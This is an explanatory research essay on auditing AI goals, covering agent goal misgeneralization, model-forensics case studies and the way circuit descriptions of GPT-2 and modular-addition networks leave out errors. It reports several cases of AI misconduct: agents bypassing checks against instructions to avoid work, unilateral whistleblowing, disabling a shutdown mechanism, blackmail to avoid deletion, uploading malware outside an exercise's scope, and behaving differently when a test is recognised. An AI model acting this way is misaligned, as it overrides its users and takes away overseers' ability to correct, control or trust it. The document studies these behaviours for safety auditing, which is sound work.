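The model was much worse at accounting for the effects of training order. Reversing the two stages could change an agent's preferences considerably, yet a simpler model that ignored the order did almost as well as the full one. All the agents used the same training algorithm and type of network. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, so they couldn't directly measure how much chance affected the result. The model treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its features, so it would miss an agent that liked red crosses but not red things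 or crosses in general. The tests measured choices between objects, so they could easily have missed an attraction to a place in the maze.

An auditor could use a model like this to decide which proxies to test first. She would still have to run the tests.

### A policy that follows walls

Sometimes the learned rule is simple enough to read. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, trains agents whose policy is a decision tree, a branching series of tests that each compare one feature of the situation with a threshold. In one case study, the agent has to reach a goal square on a small grid while avoiding lava. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), an earlier report of the same case, traces the agent's path along the wall to the goal in the top right corner.

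The tree shows that the agent tries to keep an empty space on its left, which takes it along the wall, and that it avoids lava. Its path alone could also suggest that it was seeking the goal square, or perhaps the corner. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. The remedy was to retrain it on varied layouts.

Marton presents this as a way of detecting goal misgeneralization, but the label fits poorly because the agent didn't go on to achieve something else. Describing its goal as following walls wouldn't help us predict any detours or recoveries that the wall-following rule doesn't already predict.

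The case also shows that the three scores can't distinguish a missing skill from a rule without a goal. A wall-follower does well in training levels and scores badly on both goals once the layout changes, just like the agent in the table that gets stuck when the coin moves. The auditor can read the rule in a tree, but with a neural network she has to guess the cue and test it, for example by adding a wall that leads nowhere and seeing whether the agent follows it.

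### Goals that nobody thought to test

The main objection to this method is that the auditor can only measure proxy return for proxies she has thought of. Suppose she had tested whether the sphere-visiting agent preferred red spheres, but had not considered that it might be following its partner. The agent would have scored badly on both the intended goal and the proxy, and she would have recorded a capability failure, missing the correct and more dangerous diagnosis that it had learned a different goal.

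The objection is correct. If an agent also performs well where the proxy and the intended goal agree, a high proxy score is good evidence that it learned a different goal, but a low score is evidence only against that proxy, because the agent may have learned some other goal.

She can make the list of proxies longer. In a small grid she can include every square, as Langosco and colleagues did. But they concede that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments and that it is hard to choose a sensible list of goals. Researchers have also looked inside a maze-solving network for the parts that steer it, and this kind of work may suggest proxies to add.

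Another approach, minimax-regret training, searches for failures without naming a proxy. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent then trains on them. If the agent ignores the cheese, its regret is high wherever the cheese is far from the corner, so the adversary tends to find those levels without being given the corner as a proxy. An ideal version of this training provably prevents goal misgeneralization for every proxy within the space of possible levels. In experiments, the adversaries usually raised the share of distinguishing levels well above that in the original mixture.

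An auditor could run the same search on a finished agent, but the results depend on whether she searches for low return or high regret. When the researchers had the adversary look for the lowest return in the corner maze, in most cases about 80% of the levels it collected were unsolvable. Regret avoids this problem because the best possible score in an unsolvable level is zero, and no policy can fall short of it. But to calculate regret, she needs to know the best possible score. In the keys-and-chests task, the researchers' practical estimate of that score was poor enough to mislead one of the adversaries, and the agents it trained did worse than those trained by the standard method.

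A successful search shows only where the agent fails, and an incapable agent has high regret too, so the auditor still has to find out what the agent does in those levels. The auditor could start by mapping the failures, as the researchers did. They kept the walls and the mouse's starting place fixed, put the cheese in each of 122 positions in turn, and coloured each position by the mouse's score. If the mouse succeeded only when the cheese lay near one corner, the map would suggest a proxy that the auditor could then test in new mazes.

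Shah and colleagues suggest training several models that all fit the training data and examining the inputs on which they disagree. They propose using the disagreements to decide when a system should defer to a person, but an auditor could also use them as ideas for environments that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. The method fails if all the models learn the same proxy, which is likely when the proxy is much easier to learn than the intended goal.

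All these searches can test only the situations that their generators produce. If no generator could move the coin, no search would reveal that an agent was seeking the end of the level instead. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing. They imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic that learned to book a user's meetings in restaurants, when the intended goal was to book them wherever she preferred. Few auditors in 2019 would have thought to test the assistant under pandemic conditions. With language-model agents, investigators can at least describe unusual circumstances in words and change them one at a time, but a capable model may recognize a test and behave well for that reason.

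An auditor who finds low scores on both goals should report that the agent achieved none of the goals she tested, and list them. She needs further evidence to call this a capability failure, such as the agent wandering or freezing in every kind of level, or a particular skill no longer working. If the agent still dodges enemies and takes efficient routes, it has probably kept its skills, and she should look for another goal.

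## Testing why a language-model agent acted as it did

With a language-model agent, unlike the coin agent, an auditor can read the reasoning it writes before it acts, which researchers call its chain of thought. She can also rewrite a sentence in its instructions, or a file it reads, and run it again to see whether it acts differently.

Model forensics is the investigation of why a model took a concerning action. It relies mainly on two techniques, reading the model's chain of thought and editing its prompt or environment. *Model Incrimination* combines them and tries the combination in six environments where language-model agents do something that looks bad. The investigator first uses the chain of thought to form hypotheses about the cause, then tests them by making edits and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. The tests are necessary because a chain of thought can misstate the real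 cause.

### Finding a cause by editing the prompt

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to an ordinary coding error. A short function, randomNum, takes two numbers named "max" and "min". It picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than the first number, then adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Google's model Gemma-3-27B claimed that it returns 2 to 9, and misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the two numbers "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error occurred in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working out the result. The error is systematic and has an identifiable cue, but nothing about it suggests a goal.

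In that study, another AI model investigated each odd behaviour by running 5 to 15 such experiments. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the resulting explanations are probably partly wrong or leave out important causes. They trust the measured effect of each edit more, which anyone can check by rerunning the experiment.

An investigator can remove a feature to find out whether it matters, as in the Gemma example, or she can work out what a hypothesis predicts for a new situation and then create that situation. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, investigations often start with the first kind of edit and move on to the second. Both require her to reproduce the original incident, so the developer must have kept the transcript and a copy of the files. If the agent was using live websites, an exact rerun may be impossible.

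### Mistakes and misalignment

That post defines a mistake as unwitting harm and misalignment as a knowing violation of the user's intent. This distinction only partly matches the one between noise and a different goal, because the first depends on what the model knew and the second on whether a different goal organised its behaviour.

Noise produces mistakes, such as when an agent deletes the wrong file because of one unlucky word choice. A different learned goal can produce either mistakes or knowing defiance. Suppose an agent has learned to make a program's automatic tests pass, when its trainers wanted working software. If it believes the user wants passing tests, it is making a mistake. If it recognises that the user wants working software and rigs the tests anyway, it is misaligned.

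An agent can also be misaligned without having an unusual final goal. It can work on exactly the task it was given and knowingly break one of the user's rules to finish it. An auditor who concludes that an action was a mistake therefore still has to ask whether the model learned a proxy goal.

### A model that avoided the work

The post illustrates the procedure with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers gave it a simple job in a software library: set up an automatic check for type errors (places where code treats one kind of data as another), add a small marker file, and commit the file, which means recording it in the project's history. The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix all the errors or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

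In its chain of thought, the agent often wrote things like "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", and sometimes wrote that its own approach was more proper than the user's, so the researchers suspected that it was avoiding effort. If so, it should use workarounds less often when there are fewer errors to fix. They reduced the number of type errors, and the workaround rate fell smoothly.

That result could also come from a misunderstanding. A model that finds many old errors might conclude that the user never meant it to fix them, and it would be less likely to conclude this if it found only three. To test this, the researchers described the situation in the third person and asked what should be done. If Kimi had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone, but it never did in 30 answers. If a misunderstanding had caused all the workarounds and affected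 the third-person answers equally often, the chance of seeing no such advice would have been only about 1.5%.

The researchers next tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose how broadly a reviewer would check its work, and only a broad review would find a workaround. A lazy model might choose a narrow review anyway, so they compared runs in which Kimi had used a workaround with runs in which it had fixed the errors. If it was hiding something, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after a workaround, but they never saw this difference.

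They concluded that Kimi was avoiding effort, but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They said they could easily be wrong. Kimi may have recognised the choice of review as a test, found it confusing, or been unwilling to cover up something it knew was wrong. The last possibility seems particularly important because the definition of misalignment requires a knowing violation but not concealment, and a model can knowingly break a rule in the open. Kimi claimed that its approach was more proper than the user's, which is some evidence that it knew it was breaking a rule, although it may have thought the user would agree.

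### Several causes at once

Aditya and Gerson investigated a case with no single explanation. They asked Kimi K2.5, another model in the same series, to improve an email seeking investment in a company based in Myanmar. A legal review in the company's files revealed that the company's largest client was using the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding its concerns to the email. It never did so when the researchers replaced the surveillance with mundane legal content.

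Aditya and Gerson listed six possible influences from the chain of thought. The model might have been trying to meet a legal duty, protect the investors, protect the company, act ethically, or follow what it took to be an instruction to disclose. A statement that people rarely checked the work might also have influenced it. They class this last one as an enabling factor, because it would not give the model a reason to disclose anything but might lead it not to leave the decision to someone else.

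Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate from 65% to 35%. Edits targeting legal concerns, investor protection and risk reduction each lowered it by about 10 percentage points, while the edit targeting company protection had almost no effect. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several major factors together.

Adding up the separate reductions would leave a rate of about 5%, so the 3% figure alone could come from causes that work independently. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden is better evidence that causes interact, because it made no difference by itself but lowered the rate once several other factors were removed, though in one such combination the rate fell only from 18% to 13%.

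An auditor can miss an effect like this if she removes one factor at a time. Suppose the surveillance and the country's reputation are each enough to make a model disclose. If she removes only one, the other still produces the behaviour, so she finds no effect and may rule out both. To avoid this, she has to remove factors in combination, but the number of runs grows quickly. Six factors, each present or absent, can be combined in 64 ways, and 30 runs of each would take 1,920 runs.

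The model's own explanations were a poor substitute for these experiments. They included many motives at once, and ethics was not the most common, although removing the ethical content had the largest effect.

### Unclear instructions

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes another case, in which models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, even though their instructions told them to allow it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated this apparent self-preservation and found that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. The models stopped disabling the mechanism when the instructions stated that the shutdown took priority.

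This is fairly good evidence of confusion, but a clearer instruction is also a firmer one. A model that slightly prefers to stay switched on, but gives way when ordered to, would also change its behaviour. The auditor could separate the two explanations with an edit that leaves the order unchanged. For example, she could have the shutdown stop another program that the model needs for the maths problems. A model that wants to finish the problems should resist this shutdown about as often as before, while one that wants to keep itself running should resist less.

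In a related case, the prompt told Claude Opus 4.1 to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The model blackmailed people who threatened to delete it 86% of the time with this instruction and 18% of the time without it. The post includes the instruction's effect among its benign explanations. The comparison shows that the prompt caused much of the blackmail, but the auditor would still have to explain the 18%.

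### When the model's stated belief doesn't control its actions

Anthropic's investigation of its Claude models shows how a chain of thought can mislead an auditor trying to tell a mistake from misalignment. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise. It had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. It uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. If it believed this, the upload would seem to be a mistake.

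Anthropic tested whether the model's belief about its target affected its actions. It returned to the point just before the model committed to the upload, changed the evidence the model saw, and let it continue many times. When the evidence suggested a real system, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs whichever evidence it saw, so its stated doubts had little effect on what it did.

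The model's beliefs still affected what it did, however. When Anthropic added a line saying explicitly that the target was a live machine on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. This pattern doesn't fit a simple mistake, since strong hints that the target was real should have made an honestly mistaken model more careful. It also doesn't fit a model that knew all along that the target was real and didn't care.

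Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion from the results of only about 1% of its actions. This weakens the third-person test in the Kimi case, because a model that can recognise the right course of action when asked outside the task may still have failed to recognise it during the task.

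The model's earlier actions also seemed to influence it. Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, and the model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came just before its next action, but 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. An auditor who tries such a reminder at only one point may misjudge how well the model follows instructions.

### Edits that change too much or too little

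An auditor can draw a sound inference from an edit only if she knows what she changed. She may remove less than she intended, for instance by deleting a paragraph about surveillance when another file still mentions it. She may also change something else by accident. Karvonen and colleagues used AI judges to filter out experiments that altered several things at once and behaviours that shifted with trivial changes in wording.

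One edit in the whistleblowing study is hard to interpret for this reason. Aditya and Gerson kept the files' content the same and changed who would receive the email. The model disclosed the surveillance to the company's board in 88% of runs, to a reporter in 29%, to a regulator in 23% and to landlords in 11%. They infer that the recipient's financial stake matters, since a model acting only on ethical concerns should have disclosed at more similar rates. But board members are also insiders, and the legal review was an internal document, so the model may have treated telling them as more appropriate. Investors are outsiders with money at risk, and the model disclosed to them in 65% of runs, which supports the financial explanation.

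Failed predictions are even harder to interpret. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends changing one's mind very little when a prediction fails, because the experiment may have been badly built. An auditor who always followed this advice could keep believing any hypothesis, including that a model is misaligned, even after every test had failed to support it. The post makes an exception when a positive control shows that the test works. In the Kimi case, the auditor could instruct a model to use a workaround and hide it, then check whether that model chooses the narrow review. If it does, Kimi's failure to choose the narrow review becomes much stronger evidence against the hypothesis being tested.

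### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better if it realises someone is testing it. Aditya and Gerson distinguish evaluation awareness, where a model works out what the test measures and adjusts its behaviour, from simulation awareness, where it only notices that the situation seems artificial. They consider simulation awareness less of a problem because a model that doesn't know what the test measures has no clear way to cheat. Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that the funding email might be a test, but it blew the whistle about equally often whether or not it wrote this. The researchers still excluded those runs, which made up fewer than 10% of the total. They could not exclude runs in which the model suspected a test without writing it down.

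Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. The post cites research in which Gemini models identified the bad action a test was designed to detect and then deliberately took it. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

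### Whether one can infer a motive at all

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to language models. Many motives fit any one action, and some may be quite unlike human motives. The post suggests practising on pairs of models that do the same thing for different reasons. In one rough attempt, the researchers used a task in which an agent repays a friend, Jack Thompson. One agent had instructions to secretly send money to an address with the name spelled "thompsom". A second agent just repaid the friend, but the researchers then changed "thompson" to "thompsom" throughout its transcript, so both transcripts show a payment to the wrong address. A sound method should find a hidden motive in the first agent but not in the second, and the researchers can check its results because they know why each agent acted.

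A deeper objection, which the post credits mainly to the researcher Jack Lindsey, is that a network may not have a single motive to find. It might hold a belief while processing one word and lack it at the next. One circuit might produce an action while another represents disapproval of it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives this some support, because its results suggest that part of a network can represent something without controlling what the agent does. In a simple grid world, an agent's network could still contain the information the agent needed when it acted badly. Editing the agent's written reasoning strongly redirected its choices, but editing an internal representation that predicted how decisively it would act had much less effect.

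In reply, the post defines motives as simple, easily described factors that help explain a model's behaviour across a variety of contexts. Calling Kimi lazy then means that the amount of work involved helps predict what it will do, whatever happens inside the network. This definition is close to the requirement that a learned goal organise behaviour across varied situations, and it makes the claim of laziness testable. If Kimi avoids effort only when it has type errors to fix, "laziness" is too broad a description, so an auditor who wants to use the word should test Kimi on other tedious jobs, such as correcting a long list of references.

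The reply works less well for misalignment, which the post defines by what the system knew. If one part of a network represents the user's disapproval and another part produces the action, it is unclear whether the system knew. The auditor could treat knowledge in the same way as motive. If the information that the user would object affects a model's behaviour in several settings, the auditor would say that the model knows it. For example, the model might hide the action, admit the problem when asked, or stop when reminded of the rule. Claude Mythos 5 would then count as knowing only in some respects. It stopped when told outright that its target was real, but it was about twice as likely to admit possible harm when told that its operators would not read the answer.

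## How a circuit description comes to leave errors out

After behavioural tests, an auditor may still have two or three explanations that fit the results. A circuit description may help her choose between them, but only if it covers the inputs where their predictions differ. Analysts make these descriptions in stages and can leave errors out at every stage, usually for a sensible reason.

### Naming the task and choosing the inputs

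One of the best-known circuit descriptions concerns GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how it finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. They chose it partly because a simple algorithm solves it:

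1. Find all the names in the sentence.
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

Calling the task "indirect object identification" makes the indirect object the right answer, so a description of the task doesn't have to account for the model's other continuations. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a probability of 49% on average, which left about half of its probability for those other continuations.

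The researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. In 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject. It makes sense to study a behaviour the model performs reliably, because that gives researchers something definite to explain. But the other 0.7%, about 700 sentences, had very little influence on the circuit description.

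*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on the same task. The two studies may have used different prompts or scored them differently. Wang and colleagues, for example, compared only the two names, which is an easier test than requiring the right name to be the model's first choice. An analyst who went further and kept only the prompts the model answered correctly would remove every error before looking inside the network.

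### Scoring the answer and removing parts

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in a sentence to another. Analysts find the heads responsible for a behaviour by altering some of them and measuring how much a score changes. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, the model's raw score for the indirect object minus its raw score for the subject, which averaged 3.56 over their sentences.

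Ablation means removing what a part contributes. The crudest way is to set its output to zero, but later parts may depend on its usual level of output. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps information about grammar. In activation patching, the analyst replaces a part's output on one input with its output on another. Path patching does this only along chosen routes through the network, which lets the analyst measure how one head directly affects another.

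Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred before, others use this to steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Two heads do the opposite of the name movers and lower the score of whichever name they attend to. An analyst who kept only the heads that help produce the correct name would have discarded these two. The researchers kept them in the circuit and guessed that they make the model less confident, which would reduce its training loss when it is wrong.

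To measure faithfulness, they ablated everything outside the circuit except the layers of neurons between the attention layers, which they left running and mostly did not study. If F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model and F(C) that of the circuit, then

|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

which is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. The researchers also tried a simpler circuit without the two opposing heads or the backup heads, which take over when the main name movers are missing. Its gap was only 0.1. By this measure alone, the less complete description is the better one.

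They therefore added a test of completeness. If the analyst removes the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the model, the two should still perform alike:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K

Random choices of K were enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. The full circuit passed those tests, but a deliberate search found sets with gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this as something they don't yet understand.

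Averaging can also hide errors. If a circuit's logit difference were 2 higher than the model's on half the sentences and 2 lower on the rest, the averages would match exactly. Or suppose a circuit matched the model everywhere except on the 0.7% of sentences the model gets wrong, where the circuit gave +3 and the model gave −1. The circuit would get every sentence right, but the averages would differ by only 0.007 × 4 = 0.028.

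The last stage is to state an algorithm, and the three-step algorithm never ranks the subject above the indirect object in these templates. It therefore disagrees with the model in the 0.7% of cases where the model does. The more detailed account of the heads was more useful for finding errors. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating the indirect object as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model ranked the subject higher 23.4% of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. A description based on successes can therefore help an auditor find failures, although the researchers concede that someone could have found these without it.

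### Modular addition and the parts that lowered the score

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a much smaller network that learned modular addition, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as addition on a loop. On a loop of 113 numbers, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113.

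The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised them, but it began to get new pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number on a circle, at an angle of wa for the number a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines the two angles using the identity

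cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a matching one for the sine. Each candidate answer c gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

A single value of k isn't enough to separate the right answer clearly from every wrong one. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. With k = 35, the right answer again scores 1, but the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Adding the two scores gives the right answer 2 and the wrong one about 0.01. The network used five values of k, which the researchers call its key frequencies.

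They supported this account in several ways. A formula using only the five key frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. This figure measures how well the formula matches the network's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. They also removed every component of the output outside those frequencies. The loss, which is lower the more probability the network gives to the right answer, fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸, and it also fell in four other training runs. They present this as confirmation of the account.

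The result is good evidence that the key frequencies are enough to produce right answers, but weaker evidence that the network does nothing else. If a description captured everything the network computes, removing the rest should leave the loss unchanged. A fall in the loss means that the removed parts were making the answers slightly worse.

Another of the paper's ablations had the opposite effect. Removing a connection that lets information bypass the network's neurons raised the loss to between three and four times its original value, without changing accuracy. The researchers set this rise aside because the original loss was so small. That is reasonable, but the 70% fall was from the same small loss, so it would be more consistent to treat both changes as negligible or to explain both.

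The finished network makes almost no mistakes, so describing only its addition circuit hides almost nothing. The same omission could badly mislead an analyst who examined the network earlier in training, when the addition circuit was forming but memorised answers still dominated and the network got most new pairs wrong. At that stage, keeping only the key frequencies gave more accurate answers than the full network did. One caption in the paper describes this as deleting "noise" before the network does. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) similarly describes the general algorithm as hampered by "noise", which it also puts in quotation marks, from the memorised one.

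Memorised answers follow a rule of their own, which is to give the stored answer when a stored pair appears, so they are not implementation noise, though their effect on new pairs may look patternless. Nanda and colleagues studied the memorised solution carefully by removing the key frequencies and measuring how well the rest of the network did on its training pairs, which showed them when it was relying on memory. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), later researchers explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and used this explanation to predict new effects that experiments confirmed. They could not have made these predictions if they had treated the memorised answers as noise.

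### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Two networks can give the same answers by different methods. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that networks trained on modular addition may use either of two algorithms, called "Clock" and "Pizza". A description could therefore match every output and still name the wrong algorithm. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the outputs agree, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation also match the network's internal activity. Both kinds of faithfulness depend on the inputs an analyst chooses.

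Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests a description of a network by replacing activity inside the network in every way that should be harmless if the description is true. Suppose that, according to the description, part A checks whether the first number in the input is above 3, part B checks whether the second number is, part D computes whether either check succeeded, and part C doesn't matter. The first numbers of (5, 6) and (8, 0) are both above 3, so the analyst can replace A's activity on one input with its activity on the other. She can replace C's activity with its activity on any input. She works back from the output, makes all these replacements at once, and measures how well the altered network performs. A score of 100% means its loss equals the original network's, and 0% means it does no better than it would with the correct answers shuffled.

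The test can be demanding. A simple hypothesis about induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence of words as it went before, recovered only 35% of a small language model's performance. After several refinements, it recovered 86%. A description of a network that checks whether brackets balance recovered 72% when the researchers tested all the description's claims together. One of the post's authors later admitted being confused about what such percentages mean, particularly whether an explanation that scores 50% is mostly right or basically wrong.

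Redwood Research describes two limitations that matter a great deal for an audit:

- If two features always occur together in the data, the method can't tell which of them a part detects. On the coin agent's training levels, a hypothesis that some units detect the coin would score as well as the hypothesis that they detect the end of the level.
- A network may contain parts that suppress a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, these parts only do harm, so a description that leaves them out can look better than it is. The two opposing heads in GPT-2 small may be an example.

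The theory in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) instead treats both the description and the network as systems of causes and effects, and defines when one is a simplification of the other. Its main experiment is the interchange intervention. In both the description and the network, the analyst sets an internal variable to the value it would have had on another input, then checks whether their outputs still agree.

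Suppose that, according to a circuit description, a network adds 23 and 45 column by column and certain units hold the carry. This sum has no carry, but 28 + 45 does. If the analyst copies the activity of those units from 28 + 45 into the network's run on 23 + 45, the description predicts an output of 78 instead of 68. If the network also outputs 78, that supports the description, although 78 is the wrong answer to 23 + 45. The share of such experiments in which the network's output matches the prediction is called interchange intervention accuracy.

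This measure doesn't reward right answers, but it can test only hypotheses somebody proposes. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that analysts who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the real causal structure.

### A second rule on 40 inputs

Suppose a network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 99, so there are 10,000 possible inputs. It adds them correctly except on the 40 inputs where the first is 57 and the second is 60 or more, for which it outputs 5. An analyst who describes the network as an adder is right about its output on the other 9,960 inputs, or 99.6%.

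| How the analyst scores the description | "It adds" | "It adds, except on those 40 inputs" |
|---|---|---|
| Against the correct sums | 100% | 99.6% |
| Against the network's outputs | 99.6% | 100% |
| Against the network's outputs, using only inputs it gets right | 100% | 100% |

If the analyst scores the descriptions against the correct sums, the false description scores higher than the true one. If she finds and ablates the units that produce the answer 5, the network's accuracy rises from 99.6% to 100%, and she could take this as confirmation that the rest of the network is the real circuit.

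Scoring against the network's own outputs ranks the descriptions correctly, but the difference in scores is small, and it would be just as small if the 40 errors were scattered randomly over all 10,000 inputs. To find out whether the errors are random, she has to look at the 40 inputs themselves. When she lists them, she can easily see that the description is wrong on every input where the first number is 57 and the second is at least 60.

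Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a formal standard for judging a description by its agreement with the network. A simplified version of one of their requirements is

P(description's output = network's output) ≥ 1 − ε

where the probability is over inputs drawn from a chosen distribution and ε is the rate of disagreement that the analyst will accept. They also require the intermediate steps to agree, and the network's output to stay nearly the same when steps of the description replace parts of the network. Testing each step separately isn't enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 0.4% of inputs, the whole description could be wrong on up to 4%.

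The adder description passes this simplified requirement if ε is 1% and fails if ε is 0.1%. If the 10,000 inputs were a random sample from a larger set, the method Palumbo and colleagues use for confidence intervals would put the true rate of disagreement between about 0.29% and 0.54%. The analyst would then have a quite precise estimate of how often her description fails, but the estimate would not identify the kinds of inputs on which it fails.

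The rate also depends on who uses the network. Suppose a shop sells an item for 57 pence and mostly uses the network to add delivery charges of 60 pence or more. Almost every answer would be 5, although neither the network nor its description had changed.

### Whether such descriptions assume a norm of correctness

Circuit descriptions arguably contain a hidden judgement about what the network ought to do. The analyst picks a task with a right answer, scores parts of the network by how much they contribute to that answer, and treats anything that lowers the score as noise. The result looks like a plain account of a mechanism, but the analyst used the intended task to decide what to include. Nanda and colleagues' use of the 70% fall in loss supports this argument, as does the choice of logit difference in the study of GPT-2 small. If a network had learned a different goal, the analyst could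 dismiss evidence of that goal as noise.

The opposing argument is that circuit descriptions don't have to leave errors out. Palumbo and colleagues' requirements need only the network's outputs, whether or not they are correct. An interchange intervention can support a description by producing a wrong answer. Redwood Research explicitly allows a hypothesis to include an imperfect rule, which then predicts that the model will be wrong on certain inputs. Wang and colleagues kept two heads that worked against the right answer. An analyst could therefore use the same tools to describe a quadder as a quadder.

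The opposing argument is right about the tools, because scoring a description by its agreement with the network doesn't favour correct behaviour as such. Suppose the network behaves like Kripke's quadder, which adds when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise answers 5. On the 10,000 pairs from 0 to 99, it gives the correct sum about 32% of the time, so the description "it adds" scores about 32%, while "it always answers 5" scores about 68%.

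Scoring a circuit description by how often it agrees with the network favours the network's common behaviour. Developers keep training a network until it is usually right on inputs like those in training, so in most finished networks the common behaviour is also the correct behaviour. An analyst who samples inputs from the training distribution and accepts 1% disagreement with the network will then leave out nearly the same cases as one who scores against the right answers. She assumes only that rare behaviour doesn't matter for her purposes, but her description omits the same things as if she had assumed it was mistaken.

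So the norm can come back through the choice of inputs and the threshold ε. This clearly happens if the researcher drops inputs because the network got them wrong, and it also happens if she chooses ε by asking how well an adder ought to perform. She can avoid it by choosing inputs that cover the situations where the network will operate and reporting every recurring disagreement, however rare. Someone still has to decide which situations to cover, but that judgement is about what matters to the users, not about which of the network's outputs count as its real behaviour.

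A threshold for how often a description must be right can easily become a limit on which inputs the description covers. According to a comment under Redwood Research's post, an earlier causal abstraction paper from Geiger's group measured a hypothesis by the size of the largest set of inputs on which the hypothesis was perfect. For the adder description, that set would contain 9,960 inputs. This is a fair measurement, but an auditor would want to see the 40 inputs outside the set.

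### When idealization is legitimate

Philosophers of science have defended simplifications of this kind. Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), argues that scientists often make assumptions they know to be false and don't plan to correct, because the assumptions help people understand causal patterns that many untidy systems share. Population geneticists, for instance, often treat a population as infinitely large, which removes the effects of chance and makes the effects of natural selection easier to see.

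By this standard, "the network adds by combining angles on a circle" is a good explanation. It accounts for how the network gets nearly all its answers, and Nanda and colleagues found the same pattern in all five runs they examined, although the key frequencies differed. Listing every small deviation would make the description longer and teach a reader less about how such networks add. Someone comparing networks or studying how a skill develops during training can safely use the simpler version.

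Writers on biological mechanisms offer a related defence. Justin Garson argued in *The Functional Sense of Mechanism* (2013) that a mechanism always serves a function. On this view, a heart has a mechanism for pumping blood but no mechanism for heart attacks, which occur when the pumping mechanism breaks down. An analyst could similarly say that the network has a mechanism for adding and that its wrong answers are breakdowns, which a description of the mechanism may omit.

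This works for a network whose errors come from imprecise weights, but not for the network with the second rule, because training left it answering 5 on those inputs and nothing has broken down when it does. To call this a malfunction, someone must first decide that the network's function is to add. Carl Craver, another philosopher of mechanisms, holds that such decisions depend partly on investigators' interests. The designers can supply the function, as they could for the quadder, but the network still has the second rule, whatever they intended.

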